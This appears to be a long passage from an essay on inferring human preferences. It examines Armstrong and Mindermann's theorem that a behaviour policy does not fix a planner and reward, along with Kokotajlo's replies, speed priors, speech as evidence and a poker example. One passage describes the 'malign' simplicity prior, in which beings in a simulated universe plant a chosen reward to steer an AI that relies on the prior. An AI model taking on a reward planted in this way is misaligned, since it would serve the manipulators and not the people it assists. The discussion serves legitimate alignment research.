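**Proposition 8.** In a c-reasonable language, the complexity of any compatible pair (p, R) differs from the complexity of (−p, −R) by at most c bits.

Negating both parts of a pair adds at most c bits, by the definition of a c-reasonable language. Negating them again gives back the original pair and also adds at most c bits, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other.

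In the original account, the runner wants to run and fails. Negating that account gives running a reward of −1 and leaves television at 0, so she would rather watch television every evening. On Saturdays she goes for a run because she picks the worse option. On weekday evenings she sits down whatever the reward, as in the original account. A program using the original account would book a running partner every evening, while one using the negated account would never book one.

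Suppose the program gives probability q to the original reward R and 1 − q to −R, and rules out everything else. The expected reward for each action is then

q·R + (1 − q)·(−R) = (2q − 1)·R.

At even odds, q is ½ and the expected reward for every action is 0, so the program has no basis for choosing between them. If the original account is 5 bits shorter, the odds are 32 to 1 in its favour, q is 32/33, and the expected reward is 31/33, or about 0.94, of the original. Multiplying every reward by 0.94 doesn't change which timetable is best, so the program would act as if it were certain that she wanted to run.

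A much smaller advantage would be enough to favour the same timetable in this two-way comparison. If the original account is a single bit shorter, the odds are 2 to 1 and the expected reward is a third of R. Proposition 8 is therefore a weaker obstacle than it might seem, since it doesn't imply that the odds are close to even.

But the 5 bits could just as well favour the negated account. The expected reward would then be −0.94 times the original, and the program would confidently do the opposite of what she wants. Which account is shorter could depend on something as trivial as whether the language has a built-in instruction for finding a maximum or a minimum. Many engineers write down costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, and in a language built for them, the account with the wrong sign might be shorter. A simplicity prior can favour a reward over its opposite, but Armstrong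 and Mindermann give a good reason not to trust that choice without other evidence about which sign is right.

The same problem applies to all compatible pairs, because every pair has an opposite. If each pair had the same complexity as its opposite, the rewards would cancel, and the expected reward for every action would be 0. A program that averages over the pairs can therefore get guidance only from differences in complexity between each pair and its opposite.

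### Counting running time

A short program can take a very long time to run. People have to decide within seconds or minutes, so an observer could reasonably favour explanations that are quick as well as short. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar suggestion. He thought the intended pair would be quick to compute, but that an account that treats the person as fully rational and every bias as a goal would probably be slow.

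The greedy pair looks slow at first. To choose an action, the greedy planner checks the reward for every possible action. For each one, R_π computes what the person would do and checks whether the action matches. With 1,000 possible actions, the program computes the person's policy 1,000 times, although once would be enough.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of complexity that include running time. Let α_p and α_R be programs for the planner and the reward, l the length of a program, and t the time it takes to run the planner on the reward. The measures are

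Kt = the smallest value of l(α_p) + l(α_R) + log t,

KT = the smallest value of l(α_p) + l(α_R) + t.

Running the policy 1,000 times instead of once adds about 10 bits to Kt, using base-2 logarithms, but far more to KT, which counts every step in full. If computing the policy takes a million steps, the greedy pair needs about a billion, so a prior based on KT would give it almost no probability.

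By Proposition 10, the indifferent pair remains close to the minimum complexity under both Kt and KT. The greedy pair and its negative do too if planners can read the source code of the reward function.

The planner in the indifferent pair does not use the reward, so the program computes the policy once and stops. This takes about as long as running the policy alone, and no account of someone's behaviour can produce that behaviour faster than the fastest program for it.

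Armstrong and Mindermann rescue the greedy pair with a trick that they call wrapping. They write the program for R_π in a standard, recognisable form, with the program for the policy inside it. They then add a check to the greedy planner, which works in three steps:

1. The planner reads the source code of the reward function and checks whether it has the standard form.
2. If it does, the planner takes out the policy program, runs it once and returns its answer.
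3. If it doesn't, the planner compares the rewards of all the actions in the usual way.

The new planner returns the same output as the old one for every reward function, but avoids the repeated computation on R_π. The wrapping adds only a little length and running time, and a similar wrapping works for the negated pair.

One could object that this changes the problem, because a planner that reads source code can distinguish two programs that compute the same reward function, while the original definition treats them as the same input. Under that definition, KT might exclude the greedy pair and its negative, but would leave the indifferent pair with its zero reward.

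The paper only sketches a proof of Proposition 10, which has the same gap as Proposition 7. The degenerate pairs are close to the minimum on the new measures, but the intended pair could be closer. If the quickest short way to compute the runner's behaviour is to apply her real planner to her real wants, the indifferent pair has to include that computation and add a wrapper. Speed priors therefore don't refute the argument, but they haven't been proved to fail.

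Armstrong and Mindermann expect similar tricks to work for many other measures, and conclude that no form of simplicity seems to be enough. Rohin Shah was more cautious in his introduction to Armstrong's post. He noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to regularisation, the penalties on complicated models that machine-learning engineers use in practice, though he still took it as a sign that regularisation would not be enough. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked for human evidence replied, in effect, that engineers already know this. The reviewer wrote that regularisation doesn't guarantee finding the true reward, but that the results perform well enough and come with some guarantees. That is a fair defence of methods that fix the planner in advance, as most do, but a weaker defence of methods that must also learn the planner.

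### Limits on the planner, the reward or both

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, as some readers have suggested, still allows at least one degenerate pair. A limit on the reward allows the indifferent pair, because its reward is 0 and no reward is simpler. The greedy planner and its negative easily meet a limit on the planner, because all the detail about the person is in the reward.

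Another suggestion is that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each puts almost all of its complexity into one part. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one can divide the complexity between the two parts in any proportion by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

For the runner, suppose the hybrid uses the indifferent pair on weekday evenings and the greedy pair on Saturdays. Its planner then has her sit down on weekday evenings whatever the reward, and takes the action with the highest reward on Saturdays. The account on which she wants to run and fails has the same planner, but its reward gives 1 to running on a weekday evening, while the hybrid's gives 0. A program that used the hybrid would book her a running partner for Saturday and have no reason to book one for the rest of the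 week. So a rule about balance can lead to the right planner and still give the wrong reward for the evenings when she needs help.

Armstrong and Mindermann admit that such a hybrid may not be the simplest balanced pair, but they see no reason to think a reasonable pair would be simpler. They also complain that most suggestions of this kind come from a wish to avoid the theorem rather than from a principled idea of what planners and rewards are. The motive for a rule doesn't affect whether it works, but it matters when deciding how far to trust the rule where nobody can check the answer.

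A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a rule with a clearer rationale. The reward should be simple, and the planner should be effective, meaning that the person's behaviour achieves much more of the reward than random behaviour would. This rule excludes all three degenerate pairs, because no behaviour does better than any other under the zero reward, the greedy pair's reward is as complicated as the policy, and the negated greedy planner does as badly as possible. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has since proposed a measure that also excludes them.

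The commenter noticed that his own rule tends to pick out simple things that people do on the way to their goals. His example was increasing entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, which nearly everything people do has as an effect. Similarly, almost everyone who pursues anything earns money, and "more money" is much shorter to describe as a reward than the mixture of things people spend it on. Another reader doubted the requirement of effectiveness itself. If people were making a terrible future more likely than random behaviour would, the rule would lead an AI to infer that they wanted that future.

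Armstrong replied that particular pairs are easy to exclude by telling the program that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational. But he expected many other wrong rewards to remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and he thought that an engineer who had excluded them all would in effect have written the right reward by hand. The commenter with the sandwich disagreed, and thought that a few plain rules, tested on a large set of examples of what people do and don't do, might exclude most of the harmful rewards. Armstrong asked to see the rules written out, and suspected that the more explicit they became, the harder they would look to get right.

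## Whether the intended explanation could be the simplest one

Proposition 7 does not show which compatible pair is the simplest. In Conjecture 9, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, the *intended pair*, the one that people would judge reasonable, is much more complex than the simplest pair. If they are right, a program that relies on a simplicity prior will almost certainly choose a different pair, but if the intended pair is the simplest, the program will find it.

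Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture and call these arguments "mostly qualitative". A proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable pair, and anyone with such a definition could simply search for the pair that fitted it. Their arguments instead concern how complex human judgements of rationality are.

### Three arguments that the intended pair is long

The first argument is that an accurate pair has to contain a great deal of numerical information about bias. People make systematic mistakes whose size varies from case to case. For instance, an irrelevant number can sway what someone will pay, and seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. An accurate pair has to give the size of each such effect, perhaps for each person, and it also implies a regret in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann think people overlook how much detail this requires because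 judging someone else's mistakes feels effortless. They compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills that come easily to people, such as social skills, can be very hard to program.

The second argument is that the policy leaves many choices open. Two observers who know everything a person does can still disagree about which of her actions are mistakes. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture also disagree about which gambles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can affect the values people report. A particular decomposition therefore gives information about the person who made it, including their culture and how they were asked. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the intended pair contains a lot of information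 that the policy does not.

The third argument is that nobody has found a simple recipe, although people have studied rationality for thousands of years. The philosopher John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two agree, but philosophers still dispute what this requires. Economists have a more explicit method, revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they want. Taken too far, it implies that someone who fails to reach a goal wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this long failure as indicative rather than proof.

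### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy. He does not believe it, but he objects that Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives very little reason to reject it.

The runner's week is too short to show why the hypothesis might be true, because "television on weekdays, run on Saturdays" is already about as brief as a description can be. Suppose the observer also knows 40 of her other habits. For example, she buys new running shoes every spring, enters races, and sets an alarm for weekday evenings but then switches it off. Listing these habits separately might take 10 bits each, or 400 bits in all. If it takes 110 bits to say that she wants to run but gives in when she is tired, and each habit then needs only 2 more bits, the total is 110 + 80 = 190 bits. The shortest program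 for her behaviour would then compute what someone with that wish and that weakness would do.

A programmer could build all three degenerate pairs by adding a few instructions to this 190-bit program. Each would contain her wish and her weakness and be slightly longer than the original pair. Kokotajlo points out that a search starting with the shortest programs would reach the intended pair first. This is consistent with Proposition 7.

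A narrow lead could be enough. Suppose the intended pair is only 2 bits shorter than each of four rivals (the three degenerate pairs and its own negative). Each rival then has a quarter of its probability, so the intended pair gets 1/2 and each rival gets 1/8. The rewards R_π and −R_π cancel, and the zero reward contributes nothing. The expected reward is therefore (1/2 − 1/8)·R, or 3/8 of the intended reward R, and a program that maximised it would do what the runner wants. Many longer pairs with a shared mistake could still outweigh the intended pair, so Kokotajlo goes a little too far when he adds that, if his hypothesis is true, nobody needs to worry about pairs more complex than the degenerate ones either.

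### Kokotajlo's replies to the three arguments

Kokotajlo replies to the argument from detail that the intended pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. Human behaviour comes from a huge, messy neural network in a very varied environment, so he expects any account of it to be long. The laws of physics would probably take at least a page of code, but nobody concludes from this that a simpler set of laws must fit the same observations. This objection succeeds because Conjecture 9 compares the length of the intended pair with the length of the shortest pair that generates the policy, and the argument from detail addresses only the length of the intended pair.

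He replies to the argument from open choices that a pair can contain more information than the policy without being more complex. Every way of generating a policy, including the shortest, settles some matters that the policy leaves open. He compares a long row of 9s with a short phrase that describes it. The phrase has fewer symbols, but a reader could also learn from it how to spell "digits", which they couldn't learn from the number.

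Kokotajlo accepts that nobody has found a simple recipe for dividing behaviour into planner and reward, but he thinks a long, unfinished search by other methods is weak evidence about what a perfect search for the simplest explanation would find. He points out that physicists haven't finished their work either, and that they use intuition and rules of thumb, as people do when they judge each other, rather than testing every possible theory from the simplest upwards. Many people still believe that Occam's razor would be enough to find the true laws of physics, given unlimited data and computing power.

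### Armstrong's bias function

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Armstrong agreed that the first half of the paper's argument had much stronger formal support than the second. He then gave a sharper version of the second half. Under the intended pair, paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number is a mistake, but paying more because it tastes better is not. The degenerate pairs make no such distinctions.

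He expressed this with a *bias function*, which records how far a person's actions fall short of her own reward in each situation, according to a given decomposition. For the runner, the bias functions are:

| Decomposition | Shortfall, weekday evening | Shortfall, Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to run and fails | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent pair | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy pair | 0 | 0 |
| Negated greedy pair | 1 | 1 |

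The degenerate pairs have the same shortfall in every situation, and would for any other person too. The intended pair's bias function varies from one situation to the next, and for a real person it would be non-trivial almost everywhere.

Armstrong argued that because both the policy and the bias function can be computed from the intended pair, the pair must be at least as complex as the shortest program that generates both, apart from a small constant. The pair is therefore more complex than the policy unless some simple method produces the bias function from the policy. He accepted that such a method might exist. But nobody has found one, and no elementary operation on a policy yields anything suitable, which he took as evidence that the pair is more complex.

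Kokotajlo replied that the degenerate pairs also contain claims about bias. For example, the indifferent pair implies that nothing the runner does is a mistake. Every compatible pair therefore includes information that the policy doesn't determine, and so does every program that generates the policy. If this always added complexity, the shortest program for a policy would be more complex than the policy itself. That is impossible, because a policy's complexity is defined as the length of its shortest program.

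Armstrong answered with an analogy to two computer files, each compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture, perhaps with a small blank picture beside it. The second unpacks into the same picture and a large, detailed one. If the detailed picture is at least slightly independent of the shared one, the second file must be larger. The shared picture stands for the policy, the blank picture for the bias function in a degenerate pair, and the detailed picture for the bias function in the intended pair.

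The argument depends largely on the phrase "at least slightly independent". A photograph and its negative are both detailed, but a file that holds both needs to be only a few bits larger than a file that holds one. The smallest file for a picture of a room might consist of a model of the room and a camera position, in which case adding a second view would require only a second camera position. If the shortest program for the runner's behaviour already contains her wish to run, it needs only a short addition to print a list of the evenings on which she falls short.

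Kokotajlo therefore said that the analogy begged the question, because it assumes that the biases add something to the policy, while his hypothesis is that they add almost nothing. In the last reply of the exchange, Armstrong wrote "Indeed", but maintained that someone who thinks the bias function follows simply from the policy has to support that claim.

### What exactly they disagree about

A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity, the *chain rule*, makes the disagreement exact. For any two objects x and y,

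K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x\*) ± constant,

where x\* is the shortest program that outputs x, and K(y | x\*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it can read x\*. In other words, the cheapest way to describe two things is to describe the first as briefly as possible and then add whatever the second still needs. This form of the rule holds for programming languages in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one.

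Let x be the policy π, and let y be a compatible pair (p, R). A program that has the pair can produce the policy by running p on R, so describing both takes no more than a constant beyond describing the pair alone. Therefore

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π\*) ± constant.

The first term is the same for every compatible pair. For a degenerate pair, the second term is tiny, because a program that can read π\* only has to run it and wrap the result. For the intended pair, the second term is the number of bits needed to specify the reasonable planner and reward when the shortest program for the policy is already available. This number is close to zero according to the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis and large according to Conjecture 9. The assumption in the NeurIPS submission that a person's biases take more than 5C bits to describe on top of the policy was also about this term.

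The second term can be decisive even if it is a tiny part of the total. Suppose a person's policy takes a billion bits and her bias function contains one independent bit for each of 1,000 situations. If the intended pair needs nothing else, it is at most about a millionth longer than the degenerate pairs, but the simplicity prior still favours each degenerate pair over it by 2^1000 to 1, or about 10^301 to 1. Showing that the intended pair is roughly as complex as the policy would therefore not be enough to show that Occam's razor selects it.

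The constant c is a problem for Kokotajlo too. By Proposition 7, the intended pair can be at most c bits shorter than the degenerate ones, so a change of programming language could make a different pair the shortest. The hypothesis is best understood as a claim about a particular language, or as the looser claim that the intended pair is among the shortest.

### Estimating the extra bits

Disagreement between cultures is weaker evidence for a large second term than it seems. Suppose that people disagree about 20 yes-or-no questions about what counts as a mistake, and that a pair is reasonable whichever way it answers them. Answering all 20 adds 20 bits, so each reasonable pair has about a millionth of the probability it would have had without those bits. But there are 2^20 (about a million) such pairs, and together they are as probable as one pair 20 bits shorter. If any of them would be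 acceptable, these 20 bits don't count against Occam's razor, and only the bits that separate reasonable pairs from unreasonable ones do.

Someone could try to reduce that number by using the runner's own opinions. Her policy includes how she would answer questions about her mistakes. A short program could run the policy on a questionnaire and build a planner and a reward from the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann reject this approach because her answers would depend on her history and on how the questions were asked.

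The proposal is still useful for estimating the second term. If some questionnaire would lead to a pair that people accept, the second term can't be much longer than the instructions for using that questionnaire. A page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character, so a few pages of instructions would limit the term to perhaps 100,000 bits. That is very little compared with a billion-bit policy, but if there is no shorter route to the intended pair, it is more than enough to make the pair extremely improbable under a simplicity prior.

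The lack of a known recipe is only weak evidence that no very short one exists, because philosophers and economists have looked for rules that people can state and use, and a program can be short without being usable. For example, a program given a complete human policy and the length of its shortest description could find that description by running every program of that length in parallel until one printed the policy. If the description is about a billion bits long, writing down its length takes only about 30 bits, but the search would have to run about 2^1,000,000,000 programs. Nobody has had a complete human policy to start from either, let alone the shortest program for one.

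A better reason to doubt the hypothesis is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have no separate part for her wants. The intended planner also has to cover reward functions that she never has. If the program has a separate part for her wants, someone can change that part and run the rest, so covering the other reward functions needs no extra bits. If it has no such part, the pair needs further bits to say where to make the division. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post wrote that he would be astonished if people had an actual reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Armstrong similarly described the division into planner and reward as a stance that observers take towards a person, to predict her or to find out what she wants, and not as a natural fact. Kokotajlo was less sure, but he too expects that the simplest account of a human mind will not divide neatly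 in two, so people will have to debate which parts count as wants.

The same commenter offered a quicker argument. If N decompositions have about the same complexity as the correct one, the correct one has a 1/N chance of being the simplest, which is close to zero when N is large. Kokotajlo replied that the correct one is not a random member of the group. Any theory T has many variants that add a small twist without changing its predictions. Each variant has about the same complexity as T but is longer, so T is always the simplest of the group. The commenter saw the appeal of this argument for physics when data are unlimited, but said it "just seems flatly false" for planners and rewards.

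Kokotajlo's reply defeats the 1/N argument, which assumes that the candidates are independent, but it doesn't show that the intended pair corresponds to T. If the shortest program for the runner's behaviour simulates her neurons, the intended pair and the degenerate pairs are all modified theories. The intended pair then needs a whole theory of which neural activity amounts to wanting, while the indifferent pair needs one instruction. Conjecture 9 is more likely than not to be true, because it requires the intended pair's second term to be only a few dozen bits longer than those of the degenerate pairs, whereas the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis requires the intended pair to have almost no second term.

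### Would the same argument rule out physics?

Kokotajlo's broader charge is that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, and he constructs degenerate pairs for them in the same way:

| | A person | The universe |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to explain | policy π | history of events E |
| The two parts | planner p and reward R | laws L and initial conditions C |
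| How they combine | p(R) = π | L(C) = E |
| All the detail in the first part | planner returns π whatever the reward; reward is 0 | laws produce E whatever the conditions; conditions are an empty void |
| All the detail in the second part | greedy planner; reward for following π | laws do nothing; the conditions are already E |

One commenter thought the true laws must be much simpler than a statement that E just happens, since a list of every event would be enormous. The reply was that the degenerate pair doesn't need a list. It can contain the true laws and conditions, a step that computes E from them, and a statement that E happens regardless. It is therefore only slightly longer than the true pair, as with the runner.

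The three arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply to physics. The true laws and conditions are complicated, they settle questions that the history leaves open, and physicists have worked on them for centuries without finishing. If those arguments were enough, Occam's razor couldn't find the laws of nature. Kokotajlo allows that this might be true, but expects that most philosophers of science would not accept it on these grounds.

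Several commenters replied that the two cases differ in what people want from an explanation. In physics they mostly want to predict E, and every pair that produces E predicts it equally well. In value learning, prediction is only the starting point, because an assistant needs R. If the assistant only had to imitate the runner, a degenerate pair would be enough for her too. Another commenter thought physicists already face a similar ambiguity in quantum mechanics. An apparently random event might just happen, result from laws that only look random, or come from a list fixed before the universe began. All three accounts predict the same experimental results, but whether someone did harm on purpose or by mistake matters a great deal to how others should treat her.

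Kokotajlo agreed that prediction needs no division, but said that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different. His example is whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if someone had posted the launch codes on the internet. Physicists usually answer such questions by changing the conditions and applying the same laws. If the conditions are a void and the law is that E happens anyway, posting the codes would have changed nothing, which is a dangerous thing for an AI scientist to believe. Similarly, if the runner's planner is indifferent, she would have had the same week whatever she wanted.

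One commenter suggested a way to ask such questions without dividing anything. A program that predicts sequences could take the record of events so far, add a video of someone posting the codes, and predict what comes next. This would avoid the void's absurd answer, but it might answer a slightly different question, because the program would treat the video as real and might infer that military security had already collapsed. Someone who asks what would have followed from posting the codes in the actual world wants to hold everything else fixed, and a model that separates causes from effects is more reliable for that.

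Another reply was that observers see a physical law apply many times. A law of motion turns the state of the world at one moment into the state at the next, so the history of the universe contains a vast number of inputs and outputs for the same law. A planner turns a whole reward function into a policy, and an observer sees only one policy and no rewards. To learn the runner's planner the way physicists learn laws, an observer would have to see the same planner applied to other reward functions.

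This difference is real, but it removes the degenerate physics pairs by restricting their form, not by making them longer. If a law has to take one moment to the next and be the same each time, "E happens whatever the conditions" is not a law. Physicists can test this restriction by setting up different conditions and seeing whether one law covers them all. An observer could impose a similar restriction on planners by treating many people as one planner with different rewards, but the shared planner would be an assumption that their behaviour could not confirm.

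Armstrong further distinguished the two problems by imagining unlimited data and perfect reasoning. Physicists could then solve their problem, but observers of people would still have to decide how to divide the policy. Kokotajlo answered that physicists who knew every event would still want laws to answer "what if" questions. But a policy already covers every situation, including those that never arise, so the fair comparison is with physicists who know what would happen under all conditions. They would have no "what if" questions left, and it wouldn't matter how they divided their knowledge into laws and conditions. But an observer who knew what the runner would do under all conditions would still not know whether to book her a running partner.

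The physics comparison therefore weakens the three arguments, because it shows that a pair can be complicated, settle open questions and go undiscovered for centuries, and still be the simplest. But it gives no reason to think that the simplest account of a person contains what she wants, so it doesn't show that Occam's razor works for wants.

Armstrong also cited the result that a pair and its negative have similar complexity, which he took as a sign that this domain differs from others where the razor works. Kokotajlo replied that any theory has an inverted twin in which two changes cancel out. Such twins do exist, but in physics they are usually harmless. If physicists swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" for electric charge, all their predictions would stay the same. A reward with the wrong sign, however, can harm the person the program serves.

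### When the shortest program is a strange one

Kokotajlo has another reason to doubt his own hypothesis. Intelligent beings could eventually appear in a universe with simple, deterministic laws. They could run enormous simulations, including one of our universe, and write out Kokotajlo's complete policy somewhere in big flaming letters. A program could then generate his policy by running that universe until it finds big flaming letters and reading them out. That program might be much shorter than any description of his mind.

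If such a program were the shortest, the intended pair would not be the simplest way to generate his policy, and Conjecture 9 could be true for a reason not given in any of the three arguments for it. The degenerate pairs would still be almost as short as the policy, because they could be built around the strange program as easily as around any other.

Kokotajlo presents this as a new use of an older worry, that the simplicity prior is *malign*. Beings in a simple universe might learn that someone elsewhere relies on the prior, and choose what they write to influence that person. Here they could write a planner and a reward of their own choosing beside the policy. The policy would have to be accurate, or the pair would not fit, but by Theorem 1 the reward could be anything. A program that read out the pair would be about as short as one that read out the policy alone.

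Nobody knows whether a universe like this would yield a shorter program, and the story depends on beings with unusual motives. In a less exotic version without such beings, a program could simulate our own universe from its beginning, find a particular person, and compute what she would do in each situation. If the laws are simple and deterministic and the initial conditions can be described briefly, this program could also be shorter than a description of her mind. If the laws involve chance, the program would have to record every random event that shaped her, and it might no longer be shorter. The program would contain her wants only in the sense that it contains her brain, and an observer would still have to say which features of the brain count as wants.

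Kokotajlo suggests a prior that also favours speed. How much this helps depends on how heavily the prior penalises running time. The measure Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the description length, so a simulation of 10^100 steps receives a penalty only about 332 bits larger than one that finishes at once. The prior would still favour the longer simulation if its description were millions of bits shorter. The measure KT adds the running time itself, so the penalty is 10^100, which no reduction in description length could offset.

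The commenter who gave the 1/N argument wrote that he did not feel much better about the speed prior than about the ordinary one. Armstrong pointed to the paper's result on speed, and Kokotajlo replied that the intended pair might still have the best combination of shortness and speed.

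## Speech, brains and algorithms as further evidence

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, one reader suggested that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem. They had asked which pairs fit a person's policy, but an observer wants a pair that fits everything people observe. That includes people saying that if they were more rational, they would be exercising and not watching television. The objection has five steps:

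1. An explanation of a person should fit all the evidence about her.
2. People often say what they want, and admit that they fall short of it.
3. These statements are evidence about the planner and the reward separately, and not only about behaviour.
4. The degenerate pairs conflict with the statements. For example, someone whose reward is 0 for everything can't truthfully say that she wishes she exercised more.
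5. An observer can therefore reject the degenerate pairs and use a simplicity prior to choose among the rest.

The reader expected this to work only up to a point, in situations similar to the ones people have already talked about.

### Speaking is also an action

Armstrong replied that making a statement is an action, and that the observer still has to work out whether the statement is true. A person's policy includes her answer when a friend asks about her week, so every compatible pair, including the degenerate ones, predicts what she will say.

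Suppose a friend asks the runner on Sunday about her weekday evenings. She could say that she was happy at home, but she says that she wishes she had gone running.

| Pair | Reward for "I wish I had run" | Reward for "I was happy at home" | Why she says she wishes she had run | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to run and fails | 1 | 0 | she likes to answer honestly | yes |
| Indifferent pair | 0 | 0 | her planner returns this answer whatever the reward | no |
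| Greedy pair | 1 | 0 | she likes giving this answer | no |
| Negated greedy pair | −1 | 0 | she picks the worse answer | yes |

All four pairs are consistent with her saying it. The indifferent and greedy pairs conflict only with the content of her statement, which counts against them only if the observer assumes that she was sincere and knows what she wants. Step 4 depends on that assumption.

Even with the assumption, this one statement doesn't exclude the negated greedy pair. That pair gives television −1 on weekday evenings and running 0, so under that pair she would have been better off running. The observer would need another statement, such as that she enjoyed her run on Saturday. This would be false under the negated pair, which gives that run −1.

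Speech can be strong evidence once an observer has decided how far to trust it. If the observer multiplies a pair's probability by 0.9 for each statement that is true under it and by 0.1 for each that is false, a statement favours a pair that makes it true over one that makes it false by 9 to 1. If the intended pair is 20 bits longer than the indifferent pair, it starts at odds of about a million to one against, but seven such statements would reverse this, since 9^7 is about 4.8 million. The seven count separately only if the speaker has no common reason to get them all wrong. If she says she wants to run because saying so makes a good impression, she could say it seven times for the same reason. She also could not confirm the figure of 0.9 by insisting that she is honest, because the degenerate pairs can predict that too.

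People don't take all such statements at face value. Kokotajlo gives the example of a man who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective charities. He might care and have a separate excuse for each habit, but a simpler explanation is that he wants others to think he cares. Kokotajlo thought that people who prefer the simpler explanation, and so doubt the man's claim, may be using something like Occam's razor.

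Listeners also need some idea of how a speaker thinks. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* reports two experiments in which participants had to identify what a message referred to. Their beliefs about how well the speaker reasoned influenced their interpretation. So a listener who wants to learn a speaker's reward from her words has to start with an estimate of her planner.

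### Two programs for one poker hand

An observer might do better to examine the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Their example is a version of one that *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* credits to Xavier O'Rourke.

Alice is playing Texas hold'em against Bob. She holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. This gives her a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens. He could have any of 990 pairs of cards, so with a random hand his chance of winning is 1 in 990. But he has played very confidently, which suggests that his cards are strong. Alice can fold, or she can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, and she decides to call.

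She may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs that Alice could be following:

| | Program for money | Program for Bob's favour |
|---|---|---|
| What it uses | her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Her estimated chance of winning | close to 1 | below 0.5 |
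| Rule | call if the chance is above 0.5, otherwise fold | call if the chance is below 0.5, otherwise fold |
| Decision | call | call |

The rule in the right-hand column makes Alice call when she expects to lose, so it makes sense only if she wants to lose.

*Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* also covers the other two combinations. Alice would fold if she wanted money and believed Bob's show of confidence, or if she wanted Bob and went by the cards. Her call rules out both of these combinations, but each goal and each belief still appears in one of the remaining two.

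More behaviour would normally help, such as what Alice does when she sees Bob's cards or how she responds when he flirts with her. But she might have played hard all evening even if she was interested only in Bob, because he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent more. Asking her may not help either, since people have strong reasons to lie about both attraction and poker strategy. Letting her raise as well as call or fold would better distinguish between the four combinations, but a realistic observer would then have to consider more than four, since she might also be cautious about money or want both the money and Bob.

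*Figuring out what Alice wants* describes a possible Alice who wants love but acts in every situation exactly like someone who wants money, so nothing she does could rule this explanation out. Most people would never consider it, because they share similar assumptions about how human beings behave.

Someone who could read Alice's program would seem to have the answer at once. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what can be inferred from a policy, and two programs with the same policy can differ internally.

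### What the variables stand for

This reading of the programs relies on their variable names, which do not affect how a computer runs them. Suppose the number in the right-hand program, despite its name, is Bob's chance of winning and not Alice's. Then Alice calls when she thinks Bob will probably lose, perhaps because she takes his confidence for a bluff, and she wants the money after all.

The *symbol grounding* problem is the problem of finding out what the symbols inside an agent refer to. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it is harder when the agent is a person, because the observer first has to find out what counts as a symbol in a brain.

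*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* looks for evidence that would settle what a variable means. It uses a program that combines two estimates,

P = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂,

where h₁ comes from the cards, h₂ comes from Bob's behaviour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight Alice gives to the cards. If h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.2, then P = 0.2 + 0.8a. An Alice who wants money calls if a is above 0.375, and one who wants to lose calls if it is below.

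h₁ is hard to misinterpret because it rises whenever Alice's hand gets better relative to a random one. h₂ responds only to how confident Bob looks, so it could be interpreted in several ways. An observer would have better grounds for calling h₂ an estimate of who will win if Alice corrected it in the right direction each time she saw Bob's cards. It would also help if h₂ rose when her own cards were better.

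An estimate can be very bad and still be an estimate. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives a one-word clue and Alice has to guess which word on the table he means. Bob says "aquatic" when the words are "dolphin", "New York", "comet" and "lice". Alice chooses "New York", because her picture of how Bob associates words puts it closest to "aquatic". Suppose this picture gets worse with every round. If it were an isolated variable, an observer could just as well label it a picture of what Bob doesn't mean, and conclude that Alice is trying to lose. But if it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, it is more reasonable to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

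The post suggests that functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, could help connect human brain activity with meaning. Researchers can use it to see, to some extent, how a brain handles particular concepts and images.

### Black-box, white-box and structured white-box knowledge

Armstrong's post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three things an observer might know about an agent. The terms for two of them come from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of systems from measurements of their inputs and outputs.

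| Knowledge | What the observer knows | In Alice's case | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | the agent's policy | she calls | how she decides, and what she wants |
| White-box | the agent's algorithm and how its parts connect | she calls when a number based on Bob's behaviour is below 0.5 | what the number stands for |
| Structured white-box | the algorithm, with correct labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences" on its parts | she expects to lose and wants to | what to do if her preferences conflict |

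Many algorithms produce the same policy, so an observer can't determine an agent's algorithm from its policy alone. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a very good guide to which algorithm the agent uses. That may be too optimistic, since the shortest program could be a strange one, like Kokotajlo's flaming letters. But an observer who can inspect the agent's internals has less need to guess.

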